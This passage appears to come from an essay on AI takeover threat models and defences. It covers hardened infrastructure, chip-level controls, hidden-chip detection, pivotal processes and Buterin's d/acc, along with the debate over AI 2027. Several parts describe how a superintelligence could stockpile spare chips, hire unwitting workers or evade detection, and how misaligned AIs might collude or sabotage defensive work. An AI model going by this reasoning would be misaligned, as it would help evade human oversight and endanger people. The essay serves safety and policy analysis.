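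This deals fairly well with unknown laws of physics, but a superintelligence could also build a new weapon using known laws, in ways defenders didn't foresee. The machines in Yudkowsky's story, which run on sunlight and build copies of themselves from elements in the air, would obey ordinary chemistry if anyone could make them. Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in neighbouring rows of memory, used physics that engineers already understood, in a way the chip's designers hadn't allowed for.

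The spring has the same weakness. If an attacker can add 3 joules to it, the weight can swing 20 cm from the middle, and the old limit no longer holds. A physical guarantee therefore depends on limiting the energy and other resources an attacker can use. People would have to enforce that limit against something that may be better than they are at finding energy, materials and helpers. Even if they succeed, the proof protects only the object it describes, so a verified power station could keep running after a new disease had killed the people it supplied.

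### What the AI would still need people for

Yudkowsky writes that losing to a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-run effects of AI, replied that an AI that did this today would destroy itself. Its computers need electricity from power stations that people run and supply with spare parts. GPUs last about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in history, and much of the knowledge is held by engineers who learned it on the job.

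A superintelligence might learn to do all this itself. But AI Impacts argues that it couldn't be sure without practising, and that people could spot an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than they could tell whether an AI was lying about its goals. So killing everyone before it had practised would risk its whole future. This argument applies only to an AI that cares about the long term, but so does most of the argument that an AI would want to seize power.

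If AI Impacts is right that nearly every lasting takeover requires AI to learn to live without people, hardening would be most useful at that step. Governments could watch for automated chip factories, unstaffed power plants and large orders of capable robots.

A reader of the post objected that its author had not tried to think like the AI and had therefore missed some obvious ways to reduce these difficulties. Keeping spare chips is probably one of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. An AI that could manage with 1% of them could keep the rest switched off as replacements, which might give it decades to learn how to make more. Electricity would be a more urgent problem, but the AI would need only enough for the chips it was using.

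A superintelligence also wouldn't have to kill people straight away. AI Impacts thinks an AI would struggle to enslave or persuade everyone with the necessary skills, because they live in many countries and have different loyalties. But those people already keep the chip supply chain running for wages, and few of them know who will use the chips, so an AI with money could place an order. Its dependence on people is a good reason to doubt that it would suddenly kill everyone, but a much weaker reason to think that people would stay in charge.

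People are also working to end this dependence on human workers. Companies want factories that need few workers and robots that can maintain a power station, and some forms of hardening would help them. If verified controllers can run a grid for months without human attention, an AI that took over would not need to learn how to run it. Operators who want the dependence to last have to keep a few jobs that only people can do, such as closing breakers by hand, even when automation is cheaper.

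### When both sides spend more

Advanced AI would make both attackers and defenders more capable. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked which side gains when both spend more. Their model of software attacks starts with *N* undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*, which it fixes. The number of working attacks that the attacker can expect to have left is

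$$\min(N,A)\times\frac{N-\min(N,D)}{N}$$

Suppose a system has 100 flaws. If the attacker and the defender each find 10, the attacker expects to have 9 that the defender missed, since the two searches hardly overlap. If each finds 50, that number rises to 25. If each finds 90, it falls back to 9, and if each finds all 100, it falls to zero. Greater investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

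They found the same pattern in a model of armies fighting along a border. The attacker can concentrate its troops against a gap until the defender has enough troops to leave no gaps. They see the Maginot Line as an example. France didn't extend its forts along the Belgian border partly because of cost, so they think France would plausibly have done better if both it and Germany had had twice the resources.

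In the model, even a completely outclassed defender can stop an attacker, however many resources the attacker uses, by finding every flaw in the system. If the defender finds only 50 of 100 flaws, an attacker who finds them all can still use the other 50. Proofs can reduce the number of flaws the defender has to find. Suppose a proof rules out 80 of the 100 before anyone starts searching. A defender who can find only 20 flaws would have left 80 open to a perfect attacker without the proof, but now finds all that remain. This is a numerical version of Tegmark and Omohundro's claim about provable impossibility.

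The model's result depends on some generous assumptions. One is that nobody adds new flaws during the search, but AI agents are now writing enormous amounts of unverified code. Another is that all flaws are equally easy to find, but the 20 that a proof leaves may well be the strangest. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar tools and so tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the formula predicts.

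To see whether the pattern applies elsewhere, they list four conditions that together guarantee it:

- Full protection at any one point stops attacks there.
- A defender who spends enough can fully protect every point.
- A defender who spends less leaves a gap that the attacker can use.
- The whole attack fails if it fails everywhere, but has a real chance if it gets through anywhere.

Verified software can meet all four conditions within the part of a system covered by its proof. The world as a whole probably doesn't meet the first two. A warning doesn't make someone immune to a persuasive argument, and nobody has a list of all the technologies a superintelligence could invent. Garfinkel and Dafoe left deceptive messages and pathogens for future work. Even in a well-defined case such as missiles fired at a warship, they thought more spending would probably always help the attacker, because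 defensive missiles would get in one another's way before they could form a complete shield.

The defenders have another handicap that the model doesn't include. People who don't trust their own most powerful AI can safely use it for work that a proof checker can verify, but they can't simply follow its advice about propaganda or biology, while a hostile AI can use its full ability in every field. More powerful AI therefore helps defenders most in software, and may help attackers more than defenders in areas where proofs can't check the AI's work.

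### Installing defences in time

AI has become much better at writing the verified programs that hardening requires. In 2024, Omohundro cited a forecast that AI would prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026, and the verified programs AI has produced since then suggest the forecast was close. He also expected the transition to provably safe systems to be very hard, and said it "may involve great hardship and loss of life", because attackers would target older systems that weren't designed with proofs in mind.

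Replacing those systems takes years, and AI keeps advancing in the meantime. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the computing power used to train frontier AI has doubled about every six months. If that continued, frontier training runs would grow about a thousandfold in the five years a power company might take to replace its equipment. More computing power doesn't translate directly into more danger, but equipment designed to resist the AI of the first year might face very different AI in the fifth.

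If AI went from human level to vastly superhuman in weeks, people would have to rely on the defences already in place, but if the change took several years, they could use each generation of AI to prepare for the next.

A proof doesn't get weaker as attackers get smarter, so it makes sense to start by verifying software that people rarely change. But this doesn't protect systems that nobody has replaced yet, and an attacker with a choice of targets can pick one of those.

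### Limits built into AI chips

Most hardening would help the world withstand a dangerous AI, but limits built into chips could prevent anyone from building one. Every such AI needs chips, so these limits are closer to blocking a necessary step than to closing one route among many.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest several kinds of hardware control. A chip could need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep running, an idea they credit to the physicist Anthony Aguirre. A regulator would give tokens to approved projects and could shut the others down by withholding them. Chips could also be made to work only in permitted places, and programs could carry expiry dates after which no chip would run them. Omohundro hopes that such hardware would firmly limit the computing power an AI can get and its ability to copy itself.

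Later work has filled in some of the engineering. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or "flexHEG". Manufacturers would seal each powerful AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a small supervisor processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. The supervisor could stop a training run that exceeded an agreed size, or prove to an inspector, without revealing the model, that the run had stayed within the limit. ARIA commissioned a three-part study of the idea. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both new chip designs and hardware added to existing ones. The main report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), calls its descriptions of possible rules "rough sketches" and says that some may not be practical.

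The extra circuitry can be small. Ansari describes a design by James Petrie that scatters thousands of small security blocks across a chip. Each block controls some essential function and stops working if it doesn't receive a fresh licence. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or under 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but each one is exposed on the chip's surface. A single supervisor in a sealed box is easier to protect, but all the security then depends on it.

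As of April 2026, nobody had working versions of the most important mechanisms for controlling AI hardware. Ansari rated the readiness of 20 such mechanisms, from inspections to off-switches. Inspectors can already visit data centres, and governments restrict chip exports. But meters that reliably count a chip's calculations, proofs of what a training run did, and built-in off-switches all still needed research. The H100 counts its own operations, but its designers intended the counters for debugging, and the owner can access them through the chip's firmware. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. On that estimate, if work had begun in earnest that April, the controls would have become widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034.

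Checking where a chip is would be easier, though it wouldn't show what the chip is doing. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer comes back within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that setting up such a system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends developing checks like these for export controls first, partly because governments could then try out methods that a later international agreement on AI would need.

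Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to be tamper-evident, like the seals international nuclear inspectors use, because nobody can make a chip that a determined state could never open. This standard is sensible for dealing with a government that fears being caught, but it is much less useful against a superintelligence that is already running, since a broken seal helps only if people discover it in time to respond. The limits the hardware enforces therefore have to work before anyone builds such an AI.

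### Chips that nobody has found

New locks would also do nothing about chips that people already own. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could control the facilities they know about, by cutting the power if necessary, and could track new chips because few companies can make them. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. They cite a count of 20.2 million frontier chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest are traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

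A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is conspicuous on a building of that size. In the one satellite analysis cited, a classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed every one below that. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a data centre with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. If the owner is actively hiding the chips, even facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 of them can't be ruled out.

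MIRI's draft agreement would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor any group of more than 16 H100s. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is fairly typical for training, a thousand hidden chips would reach the limit in about a month, and the container with 100 would take nine and a half months. The limit is presumably well below what a superintelligence needs, so a single breach would not mean disaster. But that margin shrinks as researchers learn to get the same ability from less computing power. Companies have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on computers spread across continents, so the hidden chips need not be in one place.

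### Would the chips be a weak pivotal act?

Limits on every powerful chip might be strong enough to count as pivotal, and the AI that helped design the chips could be passively safe. But the limits would not be a weak pivotal act, because they don't require AI. Human engineers can develop the chips, and estimates suggest this would take years rather than decades. Before the new chips are ready, governments could gather existing ones in monitored buildings, send in inspectors and switch off any they couldn't check.

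Governments have not introduced off-switches for chips because they have not agreed to. If one government controlled the off-switch, it would have power over every other country's economy, and Ansari expects many states to refuse. Chips could instead require approval from several governments before a large training run, but nobody had built a prototype of that either. Tegmark and Omohundro add that a chip that disables itself when tampered with gives attackers a new way to disable it.

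Verified AI might make it easier for governments to agree. A government that suspects a back door in a foreign chip could check a proof that the chip's lock works only as the treaty specifies, though it would still have to inspect samples to confirm that the factory built what the proof described. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect more political support for an agreement if reliable checks let permitted work continue, since the alternative may be to shut down whole data centres. On this view, prevention would still depend on the agreement itself. AI's role would be much smaller than the one Yudkowsky says a weak AI can't fill, and his argument doesn't rule out this smaller role.

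Waiting for better tools risks missing the chance to limit chips, though. Such limits are practical largely because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory those processors need. Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect this concentration to change in the next few years, but Ansari thinks the opportunity is already narrowing and may last only about as long as the locks take to develop.

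## Many defensive steps instead of one decisive act

A working limit on AI chips would need chipmakers, inspectors and many governments to act over several years, and no single act would save the world. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher in Berkeley who once worked at MIRI, thinks safety should come about roughly this way. In 2022 he proposed aiming for a *pivotal process*, in which many institutions bring about a world-saving change piece by piece, instead of a pivotal act by one laboratory or one AI.

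Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet is far more secure and a network of devices can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed all of it, but a pivotal process if some companies built the devices and various countries chose to install them. Critch leaves open whether this outcome would be enough, and he doesn't predict that people will manage to coordinate.

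Critch accepts Yudkowsky's premises that stopping every other developer takes a lot of power and that anything weak enough to be safe couldn't do it. But he rejects the conclusion that one laboratory should use a powerful AI to stop all the others. Many institutions together can supply the power, and governments already have courts, police and control over the electricity supply. Critch also thinks that planning a pivotal act adds to the danger. A laboratory that meant to destroy everyone's GPUs would frighten its rivals into trying to act first. It would also have to hire people willing to attack other companies' property across borders, and its chief executive might worry that one of them would steal the AI on a thumb drive.

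Yudkowsky replied in the comments on the post, mostly with questions. He asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AIs had rewritten every system so that nobody could hack it, even with tricks like Rowhammer. He also asked who would control the pulse devices and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and he thought Critch's plan sounded milder only because it was vague.

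That is a fair objection to the pulse devices, which would need something close to a world police force. It is a weaker objection to the secure internet, because a country can replace its own software without threatening anybody.

Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, welcomed the discussion of processes but gave them only a 2–5% chance of being what saves the future, if anything does. He worried that extra steps and participants would hide a plan's flaws and slow down the most careful developers, whom he already expected to be slower than the rest. Another commenter gave planned pivotal acts about the same odds, and complained that the definition of "pivotal" excludes even a process likely to get another 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. They disagree mainly about how AI will arrive. Bensinger expects AGI to be an invention that one day starts working, and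 that somebody will then destroy the world within a few years unless someone else acts. If AI instead improves smoothly, small changes have much longer to accumulate.

### What weaker AI can contribute

Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, rejects the premise that a weak and safe system does nothing about the developers trailing it. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that aligned AI systems can shorten the dangerous period in several ways, none of which has to be pivotal on its own. He thinks they can speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is a threat, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively. Free energy means opportunities that nobody has taken yet, such as unpatched computers to hijack or easy ways to make money. An AI that escapes after other AIs have fixed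 the computers and taken the easy profits has fewer opportunities to grow.

He also doubts that the AI in Yudkowsky's stories will appear in a world like today's. He expects that before any AI can overpower people with nanotechnology, slightly less impressive systems will have either killed people in more ordinary ways or transformed research and development. Developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, so he doesn't expect an AI to be able to hide its abilities until the last moment.

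Christiano points out that a laboratory powerful enough to restrict everyone's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that governments would see such a laboratory as a threat to their existence. He thinks ordinary political persuasion is unlikely to achieve the restriction, but he gives it a better chance than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving.

Christiano accepts that if incredibly powerful unaligned AIs were running on a server farm somewhere, people would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control. In his account, hardening infrastructure gains time, but people still need aligned AIs to keep control.

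In the comments on the post, Yudkowsky asked why a reader who disagreed with him had kept the objections private, and he urged researchers to collect the problems they are trying to solve in one list. Other readers discussed timelines. Christiano put the chance of a "singularity", a runaway transformation by AI, at about 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. One commenter said that anyone who put it at 50% by 2030 should also expect less competent governments, fewer useful warnings and less progress in alignment. Another expected dangerous AI to come from a line of research that was still minor. This commenter thought the approach might take only a couple of years to go from dominating the field to being able to destroy the world, or no time at all if the leading team got it working before others paid attention.

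Four years later, Christiano looks right that AI would become very useful before it became unstoppable, at least in software, where it now finds old flaws and writes verified programs. It is less clear that anyone is closing off opportunities for an unaligned AI quickly enough, since operators are slow to install even the patches they have.

*Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky 2022) describes more fully what the careful developers would do. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic. He imagines several players crossing a minefield in which one mine can kill them all. The cautious players have to move slowly enough not to cause a disaster and fast enough that the others' AIs can't overpower them. He hopes that together they will always be able to "contain" the incautious players, either by stopping them from using a misaligned AI or by stopping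 the AI from causing a catastrophe.

In Karnofsky's account, once the cautious players had an AI they could trust, they would use it widely and urgently. It could patch security holes before a dangerous AI found them. It would also compete with dangerous AIs for money and allies. Governments would watch for reckless projects and, in an emergency, might use sanctions, cyberattacks or military force against them. Like Critch, Karnofsky denies that one actor must overpower all the others, but he doesn't rely on everyone agreeing.

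Karnofsky does rely on alignment, at least for AI of roughly human ability, and on safe AIs being about as powerful as dangerous ones. Yudkowsky's allies object most strongly to the second assumption, because they expect careful developers to fall behind. Karnofsky worries about this too. He would find the situation nerve-racking even if making an AI safe took only 10% more effort, since many players might skip that effort. Proof checking could help in a way his essay doesn't discuss. Cautious players who had not yet solved alignment could still use their AI to write verified software, though not to judge which projects to sabotage.

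### Changing the order of inventions

The idea of speeding up protective technology is older than these arguments. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed *differential technological development*. He thought people probably couldn't prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial value, but could influence the order in which technologies arrived. He argued that they should try to delay the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For example, vaccines, sensors and protective gear should come before new biological weapons, and defences against nanotechnology should come before many countries could attack with it.

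Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies to bring forward. He argued that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that having it early would help with the other risks. Someone can therefore accept his principle and still disagree completely about AI.

In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the principle into advice for governments and other research funders. They described three kinds of technology that reduce risk. A *safety* technology makes a dangerous technology itself less dangerous, a *defensive* one limits the harm the dangerous technology does to others, and a *substitute* provides the same benefit with less risk, as wind power does when it replaces coal. They argued that changing the timing can still help after a harmful technology has begun to spread.

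The plans for verified AI include all three kinds of technology. A monitor that overrides a neural network is a safety technology, and a verified operating system is a defensive one. The guaranteed AI that davidad hoped rivals would choose over mainstream AI was a substitute. ARIA's retreat from that hope shows how hard it is to get people to adopt a substitute when the riskier product is already available and works better. Defensive technology doesn't face that competition, because people can use it alongside the riskier product.

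### Atoms, bits and the fear of a single winner

The best-known version of this idea comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In November 2023 he published a 10,000-word essay, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted to speed up technology in general. Buterin wanted to speed up only some of it. He called his position d/acc, where *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential and *acc* stands for acceleration. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) credits the essay with combining ideas that people often think conflict.

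Buterin divides defence into physical and informational, and each of those into two kinds. The two informational kinds differ in whether reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is. They would agree if somebody breaks into a computer, but often wouldn't if somebody spreads a disputed claim.

| Kind of defence | Examples | What a formal proof could add |
|---|---|---|
| Physical, large-scale | Local power and food supplies, communications that survive a war | A little, in the control software |
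| Physical, microscopic | Clean indoor air, rapid tests, vaccines | Very little |
| Informational, clear attacker (cyber) | Secure operating systems, cryptography | A great deal |
| Informational, disputed attacker | Community Notes, which adds readers' corrections to posts on X; prediction markets | That the system follows its own rules, but not that its answer is true |

Most of d/acc therefore needs no proofs. The two programmes overlap in secure software and hardware, where they have nearly the same goals, including chips that outsiders can inspect.

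Buterin also likes ZK-SNARKs, which are short cryptographic proofs that a calculation followed certain rules. They can hide the data used in the calculation. For example, people can prove from a government ID that they are over 18 without revealing their date of birth. A ZK-SNARK covers one run of a program, while formal verification covers every possible run. A ZK-SNARK also doesn't show that the rules were good.

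In *d/acc*, a review of the first year, Buterin (2025) reports progress on open-source vaccines, growing interest in healthy indoor air, a breakout year for prediction markets, and the use of ZK-SNARKs in government ID. He also mentions a full day of d/acc talks at an Ethereum conference. This is good evidence that people are working on these projects, but an advocate's list can't show how much safer anyone has become.

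D/acc differs most from the plans for verified AI in favouring decentralisation. Tegmark and Omohundro want compulsory rules in all powerful hardware, and davidad's first plan called for secrecy and a special board. Buterin worries about whoever ends up in charge of such arrangements. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained why a small lead in AI might matter so much. If everyone's AI doubles in ability every year, a developer one year ahead is always twice as capable. But if growth itself speeds up, the lead widens. For example, suppose a developer's ability is one divided by the number of years it has left before some explosive breakthrough. A developer with 10 years left is only 10% ahead of one with 11 years left. Nine years later it is twice as capable, and five weeks before its breakthrough it is eleven times as capable. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, in which the first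 developer to discover some trick uses it to find all the others and takes over.

So he wants AI to spread widely enough that nobody gets far ahead. Yudkowsky sees that spread as the source of the danger, because each additional developer may be the careless one. Both risks are real, and which matters more depends on whether a world with many AIs can defend itself against the worst of them.

### The second-strongest AI

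In response to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, Buterin argued that it can. In the scenario's darker ending, an AI called Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen silently spreading biological weapons in large cities, triggers them with a chemical spray and hunts the survivors with drones.

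Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that in the AI 2027 scenario the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though the scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install some sensors, lamps and filters.

He guesses that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and a general boost to the immune system by another factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these make 18, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop even measles, though that is true only near the top of his range. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. Dividing by 18 brings this down to one or less, but dividing by 10 leaves 1.2 to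 1.8, so the disease keeps spreading. His other argument doesn't need such large numbers. An AI that already holds a strong position has a lot to lose, so a good chance of partial failure might deter it from attacking.

Buterin says such defences can succeed only if Consensus-1 does not control all the local police and armies, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and does not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

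On hacking, he expects that developers will eventually find every serious bug before they release a program, because they can run the same bug-finding AI as the attackers. He supports this with a graph of falling bug rates that he got from an AI research tool, which is weak evidence. The scenario gives its AI 100 million superintelligent copies, each thinking 2,400 times as fast as a person. His better argument is that if these copies couldn't write code that keeps an attacker out of a critical system, superintelligence would be much less powerful than the scenario assumes.

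He wants people to defend against persuasion with their own AIs, which would run on their own devices and be loyal to them. A Taiwanese app already checks messages for scams and rumours on the user's phone. If not everyone can get such an assistant in time, it might be enough to protect the politicians, officials and programmers who make the crucial decisions.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on LessWrong with comments, most of which make the point that the second-strongest AI in his scenario isn't on our side. In that scenario, the leading American company has absorbed or crushed its rivals, China's leading AI is misaligned too, and nobody has learned how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Even an aligned AI six months behind the leader would probably lose. Kokotajlo also thinks secure networks wouldn't be enough for a country like France, which would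 have to defeat an army of robots from the world's two largest economies. Another commenter, Abram Demski, adds that if the defences all come from AIs in one misaligned coalition, those AIs can fail to produce the crucial ones or produce bad ones.

Yudkowsky, who said he hadn't read the essay, asked a more concrete question. If defensive AI will always stay ahead, where is the AI that can talk people out of the delusions that chatbots encouraged in some users, and why did nobody build it before the delusions appeared?

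Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies rapid AI progress, defended part of Buterin's case. He argued that physical equipment takes years to install, so a six-month lag in AI may not matter much. He also suggested that employees could check for sabotage by asking both an AI and human experts for the fifty best defensive projects. If the AI missed an excellent idea that the humans found, that would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what counted as suspicious. He said the public today similarly can't tell whether an AI company's modest steps against concentrated power reflect bad faith or merely different priorities.

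Davidson also asked why several misaligned AIs would make a deal with one another when any of them could expose the rest to humans in exchange for a reward. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, thought that people were unlikely to offer an AI a large share of all future resources, and that the AIs might be better placed to divide those resources among themselves.

Verified AI answers Demski's objection only for software, where a proof checker can reject a bad operating system no matter who wrote it, provided the specification is right. Verified software wouldn't stop the robots. There is also no comparable check for a vaccine or for advice about an election, so Buterin's defences against disease and persuasion depend on a fairly trustworthy AI close to the frontier.

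Despite his objections, Kokotajlo agrees with the essay that it is dangerous to build up one dominant AI and hope that it is aligned. He also accepts that hostility to open-source AI carries risks, and that reality would be messier than his scenario. When protecting people is feasible, he prefers it to hunting down threats, but he notes that we deal with murder by catching murderers because we can't put everyone in body armour.

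### Who is paying

In 2025 Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry proposed a Great Refactor through the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. They wanted the American government to put $100 million into an organisation that would use AI to secure 100 million lines of widely used open-source code before 2030. Most of the work would be translating old programs from C and C++ into Rust, whose compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. Microsoft and Google have each found that about 70% of the serious security flaws in their C and C++ code are memory errors.

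That works out at $1 a line. A full proof would cost about $220 a line at the rate the seL4 team hoped for on a second attempt, assuming $200,000 per person-year. The Great Refactor would be much cheaper partly because AI would do the work, and partly because it would guarantee much less. A program in Rust can still give the wrong person access, for example. DARPA has funded research on the same kind of translation since 2024, and one of the teams it funds is trying to prove that the translated program does what the original did.

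DARPA also ran the public programme with the clearest results, a competition with about $29.5 million in prizes for AI systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source software and correctly patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average task cost about $152, which makes patching far cheaper, though it still only gains time. Britain's AI Security Institute has a smaller programme of £8.5 million for research on making society more resilient to AI.

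The largest promise comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to curing diseases and "AI resilience". It didn't say how much would go to each or by when. OpenAI also invested in two young biodefence companies that autumn. Valthos raised $30 million from OpenAI's startup fund and others, and Red Queen Bio raised $15 million in a round that OpenAI led. Red Queen's founders argue that spending on biological defence should grow along with the computing power that makes AI more dangerous.

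Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its model through Project Glasswing in April 2026, along with $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In January 2026, Buterin set aside 16,384 ether, then worth roughly $45 million, for open and verifiable software and hardware.

These sums are large for research but small for installation. If the OpenAI Foundation spent its entire $25 billion on portable air filters at $250 each, it could buy 100 million, or about one for every 80 people in the world. A promise of free AI also doesn't help a hospital with no staff to install the patches. The companies that pay for much of this work also build more capable AI, so their defensive spending may only offset a danger they are increasing.

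### When partial defences add up

Whether many small steps can do more than delay disaster depends on how the remaining danger changes from year to year. Suppose the chance that some AI destroys the world is 2% a year (an invented figure, like the others in this example). Disaster would then take 50 years to arrive on average. Defences that permanently halve the danger would raise that average to 100 years, which is a long delay but does not prevent the disaster.

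If defences instead cut the annual chance of disaster by a tenth every year, from 2% to 1.8% to 1.62% and so on, the chance that the disaster never happens is about 82%. No single year's work is pivotal by Arbital's definition, but all the years' work together ends the acute risk period. This is the best case for Critch and Christiano, and Yudkowsky's argument against weak acts does not rule it out.

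But AI progress increases the danger. If it raises the danger by a ninth every year, it exactly cancels the tenth that the defences remove, and the danger stays at 2% permanently. If AI progresses at half that speed while defenders carry on as before, the danger falls by about 5% a year, and the chance of never having a disaster rises from zero to about 68%. The same slowdown with no defensive work would only delay the disaster, because the danger would still grow every year.

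Real defences probably won't work so neatly. Proofs about software last, but some dangers, such as persuasion, may hardly shrink. If a risk of 0.2% a year remained whatever anyone did, people would have gained about 500 years rather than permanent safety. Slower AI progress would also slow the writing of verified code, but not the installation of lamps or transformers.

Buterin wants both defence and delay. He thinks superintelligence would be less risky in 10 years than in 3, and less risky still in 30. His preferred way to delay it is a treaty on the most advanced hardware, partly because the secure chips that defenders need would also help inspectors check compliance. He insists that the treaty must cover military projects, which he considers the main source of risk.

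Vitalik Buterin's emergency plan is more drastic. He would first make the developers, deployers and users of AI legally liable for harm. If that wasn't enough, he would want governments to be able to impose a "soft pause" of one or two years through industrial AI hardware. ChainCatcher (2025) reports in *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* that this could cut the world's computing power by 90–99%. The chips would need regular approval from several international bodies, and the approval would cover either every chip or none, so nobody could use the system to shut down only their rivals.

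Frontier computing power doubles about every six months, so a 90% cut would set training back by about 20 months and a 99% cut by about 40. But researchers would keep what they had learned, and the full supply of chips would be available again when the pause ended. A power company that replaces 10% of its remaining old equipment each year would replace another 19% of it during a two-year pause. That would help, but most of the old equipment would remain, so people would have to start replacing it long before the pause.

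Until recently, few leading developers said they wanted to slow down. In July 2025 Karnofsky told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he rejected the common view that AI companies all wish they could slow down but feel forced to race. If he was right, few real developers resembled the rivals in davidad's game, who hold back once they can trust each other.

That has begun to change. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to do the same. But ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, and the Associated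 Press reported that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

Actual pauses have been short. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. The power company would replace about 0.4% of its old equipment in that time. Evaluators may do more good than such pauses if they catch a misaligned model before its makers trust it. That would help answer Kokotajlo's strongest objection to Buterin, that by 2030 there might be no trustworthy AI left to build the defences. But evaluators don't install anything, and slower frontier AI development helps the power company only if somebody pays it to replace its equipment sooner than planned.
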